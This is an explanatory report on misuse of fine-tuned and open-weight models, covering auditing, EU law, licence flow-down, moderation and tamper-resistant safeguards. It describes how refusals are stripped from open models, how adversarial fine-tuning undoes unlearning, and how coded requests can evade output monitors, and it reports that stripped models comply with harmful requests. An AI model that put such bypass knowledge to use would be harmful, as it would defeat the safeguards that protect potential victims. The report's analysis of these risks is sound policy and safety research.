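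The best result, 56.2% detection at a 1% false positive rate, is fragile. The false positive rate comes from 100 audits of the five benign models, so 1% is a single false alarm. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, detection with all the tools fell to 6.2%, although a smaller set of tools still reached 45.3%.

Even a 1% false positive rate could produce many false alarms for a busy provider. If the provider handled 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 20 were malicious, the auditor would catch about 11 of them and flag about 100 innocent customers. Someone would then have to review each case while the customers waited for their models.

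Egler and colleagues attribute some of the errors to models that were fine-tuned for harmless purposes but had become less safe. Flagging the furniture shop would be unfair if the provider is trying to identify criminals, but correct if it wants to know whether the shop's chatbot will give dangerous answers. Telling the shop about the problem and offering to restore the chatbot's refusals would be more useful than rejecting the job.

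Data filters are also likely to inconvenience some customers more than others. A company that wants a model to recognise abusive messages has to train it on abusive messages, and a security firm needs examples of malware. These customers may have to explain why they need the data or move to a platform with looser checks, while a furniture shop would rarely notice the filter.

Another approach is to change the training itself so that refusals survive. *RefusalGuard* proposes one such method, which preserved more of the models' safety than standard fine-tuning did when they were trained on maths. But it can make the tuned model worse at its task. In a test with harmful training data, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.5% on the maths problems with the defence and 72.5% without it. A customer paying for better performance might object to losing nine percentage points to guard against misuse by other customers.

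Monitoring the deployed model can catch harm that earlier checks missed, because an attacker eventually has to use the model. A classifier may still fail if the request and the reply are both in a private code. Egler and colleagues did not test monitoring and left it for later work. Monitoring also requires a provider that runs the model and reviews how it is used. Thinking Machines reserves the right to review customers' use of Tinker but accepts no obligation to do so.

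On 11 November 2026, Google Cloud made end-user identifiers generally available for requests to Gemini. If the furniture shop sends them, Google can trace violations that monitoring finds to individual users of the shop's chatbot. That would not help much if the shop's fine-tuning caused the violations, because every user would be talking to a model with weakened refusals.

### When a customer becomes a provider under EU law

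The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data, among other duties. If everyone who fine-tuned a model became a provider, a furniture shop that fine-tuned one would have these duties too.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a high threshold for treating a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

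Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below that threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of data, so to reach the threshold with the same model, the customer would need about a third as much data as the developer used. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 5 trillion, while the shop's 5,000 emails might contain two million.

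Customers often don't know how much computing power the developer used. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier that passes the threshold generally has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier safety duties.

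The compute threshold is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, since fine-tuning on ten examples can be enough to change that. The guidelines leave some room to argue that a small but dangerous modification also makes the modifier a provider, because the underlying criterion is a significant change and the one-third figure is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, also reads them as requiring a case-by-case assessment. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* is more rigid, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute.

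A lower threshold would impose paperwork on thousands of companies that tune models for harmless purposes, and someone who removes safeguards to commit fraud is unlikely to send the Commission any documentation. The present rule leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer, which must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life. The Commission shifts duties after a very large modification on the grounds that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen its effects. This implies that a developer should expect small fine-tuning jobs and plan for them, which gives companies such as Google a legal reason to screen those jobs carefully, or not to offer tuning for their strongest models.

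It may not always be clear who modified the model, since both parties contribute when a customer uploads data and Google does the training. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor, in which case the customer might not count as the modifier. A Tinker customer who downloads the resulting weights has a weaker argument for not being the modifier.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. A business that sells a tuned model but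 falls below the threshold has no duty as a model provider to pass on the base developer's usage policy.

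## What happens to licence restrictions when open weights are copied and modified

A business that downloads its tuned model can also publish it, and others can then modify that version and publish their own, without the original developer's involvement. The developer's restrictions reach the last user only if the licence requires everyone along the way to pass them on and they all do so.

### How a licence attaches restrictions to weights

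The most common licences on Hugging Face, MIT and Apache 2.0, don't limit what people may use a model for. They mainly require anyone who redistributes it to include the licence text and copyright notice. Other licences add behavioural-use clauses, which forbid uses such as harassment or fraud.

A developer that wants these clauses to reach later users, including people it has never dealt with, must also set conditions on redistribution. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, written for its open Gemma models, do this through a flow-down clause. Anyone who passes on Gemma, or a model derived from it, must make the use restrictions an "enforceable provision" of any agreement that governs it and tell later users about them. They must also give every recipient a copy of Google's terms, mark the files they changed and include a text file stating where to find the terms.

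The idea resembles copyleft, a type of open-source licence that requires anyone who reuses a program's code to release the result under the same terms. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), first proposed in 2018, apply behavioural-use clauses to AI models and software. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion used RAIL licences. BLOOM's licence lets people build on the model but forbids, for example, using it to predict whether someone will commit a crime.

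RAIL licences spread quickly at first. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found them on 1% of licensed models on Hugging Face in September 2022 and on 24% in January 2024. A year later, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) put the share at 12.1% and described adoption as increasing. The number of models with these licences did rise, from about 42,000 to roughly 79,000, but their share of all licensed models halved. The two studies may have defined the category slightly differently.

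### Which models still have use restrictions

| Model | Does the licence forbid particular uses? | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 | Yes | No licence to the multimodal models for people and companies based in the EU |
| Models under RAIL licences | Yes, but the lists vary | Some versions allow only research |
| Google's older Gemma models | Yes | Redistributors must pass on the restrictions |
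| Google's Gemma 4 | No | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | No | Apache 2.0 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | None reported | Hosting companies with group revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement; very large products must credit the model |
| Mistral Large 4 | No | Companies that sell hosted models need a separate licence for any commercial use |
| Amazon Ergo | Yes | The licence must accompany every copy; hosting companies with group revenue above $20 million need a separate contract |

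Several developers have given up use restrictions. DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, praising the licence's "well-understood terms" (*Gemma 4*, 2026). OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss in August 2025. Using one of these models for fraud is still illegal, but the licence contains no ban on fraud that people who redistribute the model could pass on or lose.

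The newer restrictions mostly protect the developer's business. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*. For Large 4 it wrote its own licence, which Cornelißen explains in *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Companies need Mistral's permission to let customers send the model largely whatever they like, but not to build it into a particular product feature. OpenAI makes a similar distinction between routers and applications, but Mistral's rule covers only who may sell access, not what buyers do with it. Moonshot's conditions for Kimi K3 also appear to be commercial.

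Amazon is the main exception among the leading 2026 releases. Amazon's acceptable use policy for Ergo always applies, including to modified copies, according to Cornelißen's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). The policy forbids fraud, attacks on other people's computer systems, and deliberate bypassing of the model's safeguards. Anyone who uses Ergo for important decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must provide human oversight, test the system and inform end users. Anthropic imposes similar rules on Claude's customers, but Amazon has no account to suspend if someone runs Ergo on their own servers.

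According to IntuitionLabs, a software company, Meta does not license its multimodal Llama 4 models to people or companies based in the EU, but lets them use products that other companies have built on those models. A French programmer is therefore allowed to use an app built on Llama 4 but not to download the weights. If someone renames the model and uploads it under another licence, the programmer may never learn of the restriction.

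### From Gemma to a chatbot

Suppose Google publishes an older Gemma model under its terms of use. A researcher fine-tunes it to write better dialogue and uploads the result to Hugging Face with Google's terms and the required notice. A hobbyist then compresses the researcher's model to run on a laptop and uploads it with an automatically generated description, but selects "Apache 2.0" as the licence and leaves out the notice. A start-up downloads the compressed copy and uses it in an app that sells sexual role-play.

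Google's terms forbid sexually explicit content and list sexual chatbots as an example. The start-up's app is the kind of use Google wanted to prevent, but the start-up saw only the Apache 2.0 licence.

| Person or company | Terms they received | Bound by Google's restrictions? | Likely to know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Google's | Yes | Yes |
| Hobbyist | Google's, with the researcher's model | Yes | Yes, if they read the files |
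| Start-up | Apache 2.0 | Probably not by contract | Only if it traces the model back |
| The app's customers | The start-up's | Probably not | No |

The hobbyist broke Google's terms by failing to pass them on. The start-up probably broke no contract with Google, because it had no notice of Google's terms and never agreed to them. Google would have a stronger case if it owned a copyright in the weights, which Henderson and Lemley doubt. If it did, the hobbyist could not give away Google's rights, and the start-up would be copying the model without valid permission, even if it believed it had permission. Without a copyright, Google's main claim would be against the hobbyist, who earned nothing from the app.

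The start-up could still have found the terms. The model's name might contain "Gemma", and Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can state which model they started from. A careful company would follow that link to the researcher's page and read the terms there. If it then carried on, it could no longer claim ignorance, though knowing about terms is different from accepting them. The app's customers can't trace the model this way unless the start-up tells them which one it uses.

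The missing notice did not cause the forbidden use. The start-up might have built the same app after seeing Google's terms, or it might have used the mislabelled model for recipes, which Google allows. The hobbyist's mistake would look the same whether the later use was forbidden or allowed, so an audit of licence labels can show how often people fail to pass restrictions on, but not how often anybody violates them.

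### What the audits counted

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) measured how often modified models carry a different licence from the original, as the hobbyist's did. They collected public information on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and linked each model to the one its uploader said it came from. They compared licences for 320,065 of these links and found that the two models had different licences in 14.98% of them.

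Licence changes mostly ran in one direction. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that maximised the share of changes going down the list, which was 84%. Gemma's licence came first, and uploaders who replaced it most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT. Most of the other licences near the top also had commercial or use restrictions. The researchers suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal action. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern, since MIT and Apache 2.0 are the best-known licences.

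Many of the 85% of derivative models with unchanged licence labels had no use restrictions to keep, because more than 60% of the models that report a licence have an Apache or MIT one. Some of the other 15% changed their labels harmlessly, for example by switching between two permissive licences where the terms allow it. The study is therefore better evidence of the direction of change than of how many restrictions disappear.

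It also found that a parent model's description was about twice as long as its child's on average, and that about 30% of derivative models had descriptions containing words such as "automatically generated". A copy with the correct label may therefore still lack any explanation of what the licence forbids.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) audits the start-up's step, from model to application. The researchers gathered licence information on 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets, then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They kept only programs that loaded a model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 software projects, which they scanned for licences.

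Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 128,568 (35.5%) were judged to violate the model's licence. Most of these, 109,214 (about 30% of all links), involved a model with an AI-specific licence, such as RAIL, in a project with a permissive one. The rest included models limited to non-commercial use in projects that allow any use. Only 0.4% of links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project with a licence of the same kind.

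These figures depend heavily on the researchers' assumption that a program using a model with an AI-specific licence must include the model's licence terms, even if the program's own code has a different licence. When they applied the European Commission's compatibility table, which has no rules for AI licences, the violation rate fell from 35.5% to 3.2%.

The assumption is reasonable for a program that comes with a copy of the weights. But many of these programs probably download the model from Hugging Face when someone runs them, so the user gets the weights from the model developer's own page, with the original licence. The MIT licence on the program covers the programmer's code and does not remove Meta's restrictions from Llama. Jewitt and colleagues also report that 81.5% of projects using closed models through an API had permissive licences, and those licences clearly did not cancel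 the usage policies of providers such as OpenAI.

So 35.5% probably overestimates how often programmers break a licence. It is a better measure of how often projects fail to mention the model's restrictions. Someone who reads the licence file of one of these projects will usually learn nothing about those restrictions, and may build a product on the project without looking further.

In a follow-up audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked whether the licence texts exist at all. They traced 124,278 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In the 28,724 chains labelled only with MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD (another permissive licence), they examined the files of every dataset, model and application.

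| | Number examined | With the full licence text | With the text and a copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

The researchers call this "permissive washing" because the label offers freedoms that depend on documents nobody supplied. Even among models that had both the licence text and the notice, only 5.75% of links to applications preserved the notice.

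The audit is relevant to use restrictions because they need the same files to reach the next person, but it doesn't measure their loss, since the three licences have none. Programmers on GitHub usually include a licence file, whereas people on Hugging Face usually just name the licence in the model's description. A missing file does little harm if the label says "MIT", because anyone can look up the MIT licence. It matters more for a custom licence whose terms the reader has never seen. Large companies also leave out the file. In *Missing Apache 2.0 LICENSE File*, Hugging Face user namton1727 pointed out to Google that a Gemma 4 model had the Apache label but no licence file.

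### Automatic checks and standard clauses

Jewitt and colleagues built a program called LicenseRec to detect licence conflicts. It looks up whether a model's licence is compatible with that of the application that uses it and, if not, searches for a licence that would satisfy every component. In their 2025 audit, it found at least one such licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

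The researchers describe these conflicts as fixed because a compatible licence existed, but no project changed its licence. Changing a project's licence would not resolve the other conflicts. For example, a company that puts a non-commercial model into a commercial product has to choose another model.

A check like this would be most useful during upload. When the hobbyist selected "Apache 2.0", Hugging Face could have compared the label with the researcher's and shown a warning. It could also have copied the researcher's notice automatically. But the check works only if uploaders say where their model came from, and according to the 2026 audit, just 29.6% of models on Hugging Face name a base model. Some of the rest are original models, but someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the field empty.

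Standard clauses would make the restrictions easier to compare. McDuff and colleagues (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types and found that most of the licences banned similar things in different words. They also released a free online tool that builds a licence from 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months, and about half customised the clauses. The shared wording helps software recognise a restriction, but the tool produces many slightly different licences that users have to read.

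Neither improvement would reveal how anyone uses a model. McDuff and colleagues (2025) say that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking". A code scanner can find a program that uses a model with a RAIL licence, but it can't detect whether the owner uses the program to harass people. Fingerprinting could help show that the start-up's chatbot runs on Gemma, and a watermark, a hidden pattern in the output, could connect a piece of text to the model. Someone would still have to notice the chatbot and recognise that Google forbids it. McDuff and colleagues also suggest public forums where people can report violations, which would work better for an app on sale than for a program someone runs at home.

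### Who the restrictions burden

Many open-source developers object to any use restrictions. The Open Source Initiative, which publishes a definition of open-source AI, holds that people should be free to run software for any purpose. Its supporters also argue that complying with many different licences is impractical. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 types of licence on Hugging Face. Anyone who merges a Llama model with an older Gemma model has to follow two lists of forbidden uses, and a company that combines ten models may need a lawyer before it can release a product. One developer whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed said it was hard for people to tell licences apart.

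Licence restrictions also burden the wrong people. A hospital's lawyers may reject a model because a clause about medical advice is vague, while a fraudster downloads it without reading the licence. Licences are unlikely to stop criminals, who already ignore laws with much harsher penalties.

It is weaker against companies that do lawful things a developer wants to discourage. A software vendor may be willing to let an employer rank staff by mood where no law forbids it, but unwilling to do so if it breaks a written licence and a customer or investor could find out. Some developers might also refuse to publish their weights without such clauses. McDuff and colleagues found in interviews that people chose RAIL licences because they wanted to share their work but worried about misuse. That benefit is hard to measure, though, and the leading developers that have moved to Apache or MIT licences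 were evidently willing to publish without the clauses.

Use restrictions probably have the best chance of surviving with very large models. The smallest official version of Ergo takes up 626 GB and needs at least four of Nvidia's newest data-centre processors, so most people who run it will be companies with lawyers, or customers of a hosting company that has signed a contract. By contrast, a compressed Gemma model runs on a laptop, and the laptop's owner may have downloaded it from a stranger who selected the wrong licence from a menu.

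## Safeguards and prohibited uses after open weights are released

Someone who has downloaded a compressed Gemma model to a laptop can run it without Google. Google has no account to suspend, no log of what the user types and no server where a classifier could stop a request. If the user asks for a phishing email, only the refusals Google trained into the model can stop it from writing one, and the user can remove those. Google can fix a weakness in its next release, but it cannot update or recall the copy on the laptop.

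Someone who runs the model on a rented server still has a contract with the hosting company, which may forbid fraud and can close the account. But the company doesn't normally look at what customers do on its servers, so it will probably act only after a complaint.

### Models with their refusals removed

People who want a model without refusals rarely have to modify one themselves, because others publish such models on Hugging Face, often labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the use of these models in cybercrime, found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 language models on the site. They had been downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 downloads per model. The number of users must be far smaller, because one person or an automated program can download the same model many times. A few popular models pull the average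 up, with the tenth most downloaded having more than 2.5 million downloads.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original models that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026 and, separately, 8,164 compressed copies of such models. About 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop or an ordinary graphics card. Until November 2025, people published about 89 new originals a month. Then a free tool reduced removing safeguards to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

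Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models with such labels on the site in July 2026. This count covers only models with certain tags, whereas 10a Labs searched more widely and had GPT-5 classify what it found, so the difference doesn't mean the number has fallen since the 2025 study.

Removing refusals works very well. Stokel-Walker describes tests in which GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, complied with every harmful request after Anthropic stripped its safeguards. The uploader of one modified GLM-5.3 claims that it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, perhaps because the uploader used different requests. A compliant model can still give a useless answer, so ability matters too. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Browser makers have usually fixed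 known vulnerabilities, so these exploits would mainly threaten people who have not updated their software.

It is much less clear what people do with the models. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend them and classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. It considered the rest ambiguous, and many of these were general chatbots or document-processing tools. Most of the programs probably have few users, since they average about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of likes. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Novelists and security testers, for example, may well want a model that doesn't refuse.

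### Llama in Chinese and American military projects

In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence built on Meta's Llama 2. Two of their three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). That November, the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) brought the paper to wider attention.

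Meta's terms prohibited using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but it had no service to cut off. Reuters could report this use of Llama only because the researchers involved had published a paper about it, and otherwise Meta would probably never have known.

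Nobody outside the project knows how useful ChatBIT was. The researchers reported that it outperformed some other models, but didn't explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had deployed it. They had trained it on 100,000 military dialogues, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. This comparison is a little misleading, because Meta had already done the large-scale training and the researchers only had to adapt its model.

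Days after the Reuters report, Meta allowed US defence and national security agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald described this as an exception to Meta's ban on military use. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril among the companies involved and said Scale AI was adapting Llama for tasks such as planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta then extended the permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

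Meta's ban on military use of Llama probably held back contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which have lawyers to check licences, more than it held back the PLA researchers who used the model without permission.

Meta cannot see how the US military uses Llama either. Kaplan points out that governments can run it on classified systems and fine-tune it on their own secret data, and he leaves it to them to use AI ethically and lawfully. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic for new versions of Claude, but a government with a copy of Llama can modify it without Meta's involvement.

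### Image models of real people

The best evidence of large-scale prohibited use concerns images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Most of the models were small add-ons that make a general image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, reproduce one person's face.

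Many uploaders wrote that 20 photographs of a person were enough to make an add-on, so the target does not have to be famous. One woman whose likeness was on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. By hand-labelling models on Civitai and Hugging Face, the researchers identified 2,083 that depicted real people. Of these, 96% depicted women, and they found no sign that the people depicted had consented.

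The study cannot show how many of the models people used to make sexual images, because the researchers generated none and could not see what users made at home. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. Some uploaders were still open about sexual content, including one who described a model of an adult performer as trained on explicit pictures.

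Stable Diffusion's licence bans harassment, but its developer cannot see what people add to their own copies. Civitai hosted the add-ons, so it could see them and could have acted against the people who uploaded most of them. The 34,439 add-ons came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975.

### What hosting sites can remove

Hosting sites can delete files, ban uploaders or make people accept conditions before downloading. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, compare these sites to social media platforms but consider models harder to moderate than posts. A post can mostly be judged harmful or harmless as it stands, but a model is also a tool that people can use for very different things.

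Hugging Face handled an early case in 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan, let it post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered this. The site's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with clearer warnings and without the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and researchers who study hate speech might indeed have wanted to use this one.

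Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but not every model without refusals. In October 2026 the site removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other models on the site marketed as "unrestricted", and that another account offered a GLM-5.3 version "built for offensive cybersecurity". Hugging Face didn't answer questions about the difference in treatment. A rule based on purpose is reasonable because models without refusals have lawful uses, but an uploader may be able to comply just by choosing a less explicit name.

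10a Labs concludes that removing a single upload of a model leaves the model available through other copies. It found that people had repackaged each original an average of 2.4 times, often under other accounts and in other formats, and that copies also circulate through Ollama, a separate service for running models at home.

Its data also support a more hopeful conclusion, that removing models from the main sites would probably reduce casual use, even though a determined criminal would keep a copy. Three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. Convenience also seems to matter. One family of models powered 30% of the GitHub programs, mainly because Ollama makes it easy to install, and new programs multiplied when Ollama matured in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models.

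#### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai changed its rules on content depicting real people when it risked losing its income. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, it first made this content harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). Its card processor still dropped it from 23 May (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month, Civitai banned models of real people altogether, which 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributes partly to new laws in the United States and Europe.

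Users then organised an archive and by July had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's written rules were already stricter than Civitai's had been, since they prohibit content published without the consent of the people it represents. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that when the news site sent Hugging Face a list of such models, the company deleted some, left others online and did not ban the most active uploaders.

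Still, 5,000 is only about 15% of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Others may have moved to private collections or smaller sites, but the ban probably made most of them harder to find.

Card companies can quickly get a site that sells subscriptions to change what it hosts, because the site cannot easily do without them. They have little influence over a free archive. Their pressure also affects lawful material. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site Tensor.Art restricted pornographic models in general, as well as models of celebrities. People whose lawful work disappears have no obvious way to appeal to a card processor.

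#### Models that the site runs itself

Hugging Face has more control over Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. Many run on Hugging Face's own servers, so the site could check requests and results, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report by the non-profit AI Forensics, used a language model to examine the code of popular Spaces. They found that about 3% checked their outputs and none checked what users typed or uploaded. They then asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did so.

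Bouchaud and Semenzin also published image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned only an error message. Over one week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests sought to undress or sexualise a person in a photograph, and 6.7% of them targeted a minor. They call 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces for sexual content, but it could also be too high. They collected no user identifiers, so a few people who kept rewording a failed request could account for many of the entries. The result is still strong evidence that a public image editor without filters attracts this kind of misuse.

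In a letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked Hugging Face for an explanation, citing press reports that it had admitted a "gap" in safeguards among some developers and had said it could not technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site. A universal filter would be difficult because the site's 1.5 million Spaces run different people's code, but Hugging Face could require a check for explicit pictures in image-editing Spaces alone. A few image Spaces already use a standard, freely available one.

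European authorities may intervene. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos. In June the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that create intimate images of people without consent, planned to start on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against creating such images. That provision would be much easier to enforce against a public Space than against a program on somebody's laptop.

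### Safeguards meant to resist tampering

Developers are also looking for safeguards that survive in the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts the possible measures by stage, from choosing training data to monitoring after release. Two of the main ideas are to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it, and to train the model to "unlearn" such material in a way that later training cannot easily reverse.

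Unlearning is still fragile. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and its weights are adjusted once. One pass through the furniture shop's 5,000 emails, in batches of sixteen, would take 313 steps. An attacker could therefore undo the protection with about as much training as a small business might use to train a customer service model.

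OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models differently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it fine-tuned them adversarially and reported that the resulting versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This is more reassuring than a test of refusals, because it examines how much harm the model could do after somebody removes them. However, the result depends on how hard OpenAI tried, and outsiders can keep trying for years with better methods. The safety report calls the real-world effectiveness of such safeguards a key gap in the evidence.

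Even a perfect method of keeping knowledge out of a model would enforce only part of a usage policy. A developer can leave out specialist knowledge about pathogens without harming most users, but can't do the same for fraud, because a model that can write a bank's real emails can also write convincing fakes. Similarly, preventing the call-centre manager from using the model to rank staff by mood would make it worse at understanding what people say.

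### Whether openness is worth the loss of control

Open weights solve several problems that closed models create. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without another company storing its patients' records for a month. A researcher can test the model without breaking terms of service, which Rodriguez and colleagues had to do to test custom GPTs, and can repeat the test later on the same model. Access to a model's internals also helps researchers understand how safeguards fail. Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusals depend on a small part of a model's internal workings. This finding helped safety researchers understand refusals, but people also used it to remove them, and Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about the resulting models.

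Defenders may also benefit. When AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company detected and analysed the attack "largely with AI of our own", according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A company in that position has good reason to prefer a model it controls, since it may not want to send evidence containing stolen passwords to anyone else.

The most vocal supporters of open weights have money at stake. NVIDIA and more than 200 other companies and organisations signed an open letter supporting them in July. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open-weight models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The supporters' arguments may still be right, but their claims about national leadership are harder to check than the benefits to a hospital.

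How much risk a release adds depends on what people could do without it. For phishing emails, it may add very little. The criminal chatbots that Simonovich investigated ran on Grok's API as well as on a downloadable model, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that people can still jailbreak heavily protected closed models. Hawkins and colleagues give better evidence of added harm, because output filters on closed image generators often make sexual images of real people harder to produce, and a person running an open model can leave the filter out.

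The evidence on cyberattacks is less complete. Anthropic's tests show that an open model without refusals can do some of the work of an attack, and 10a Labs shows that many such models exist, but neither measures how many attacks happened only because of these models. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves. He was more worried about making the modified models available to everyone.

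The benefit of withholding weights also depends on which other models are available. Chinese models accounted for 1% of new uncensored uploads in early 2024 and have accounted for roughly half since mid-2025. Withholding a Meta model no better than those already available from Alibaba would protect almost nobody, and today's PLA researchers would not need the Meta model.

Releasing weights is riskier when a model can do something dangerous that no open model could do before. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by several months, while the International AI Safety Report puts the gap at about a year. That delay gives software companies time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone has access to equally capable models without safeguards. A developer that is unsure about a new model can offer it through an API first, watch how people misuse it and publish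 the weights later.
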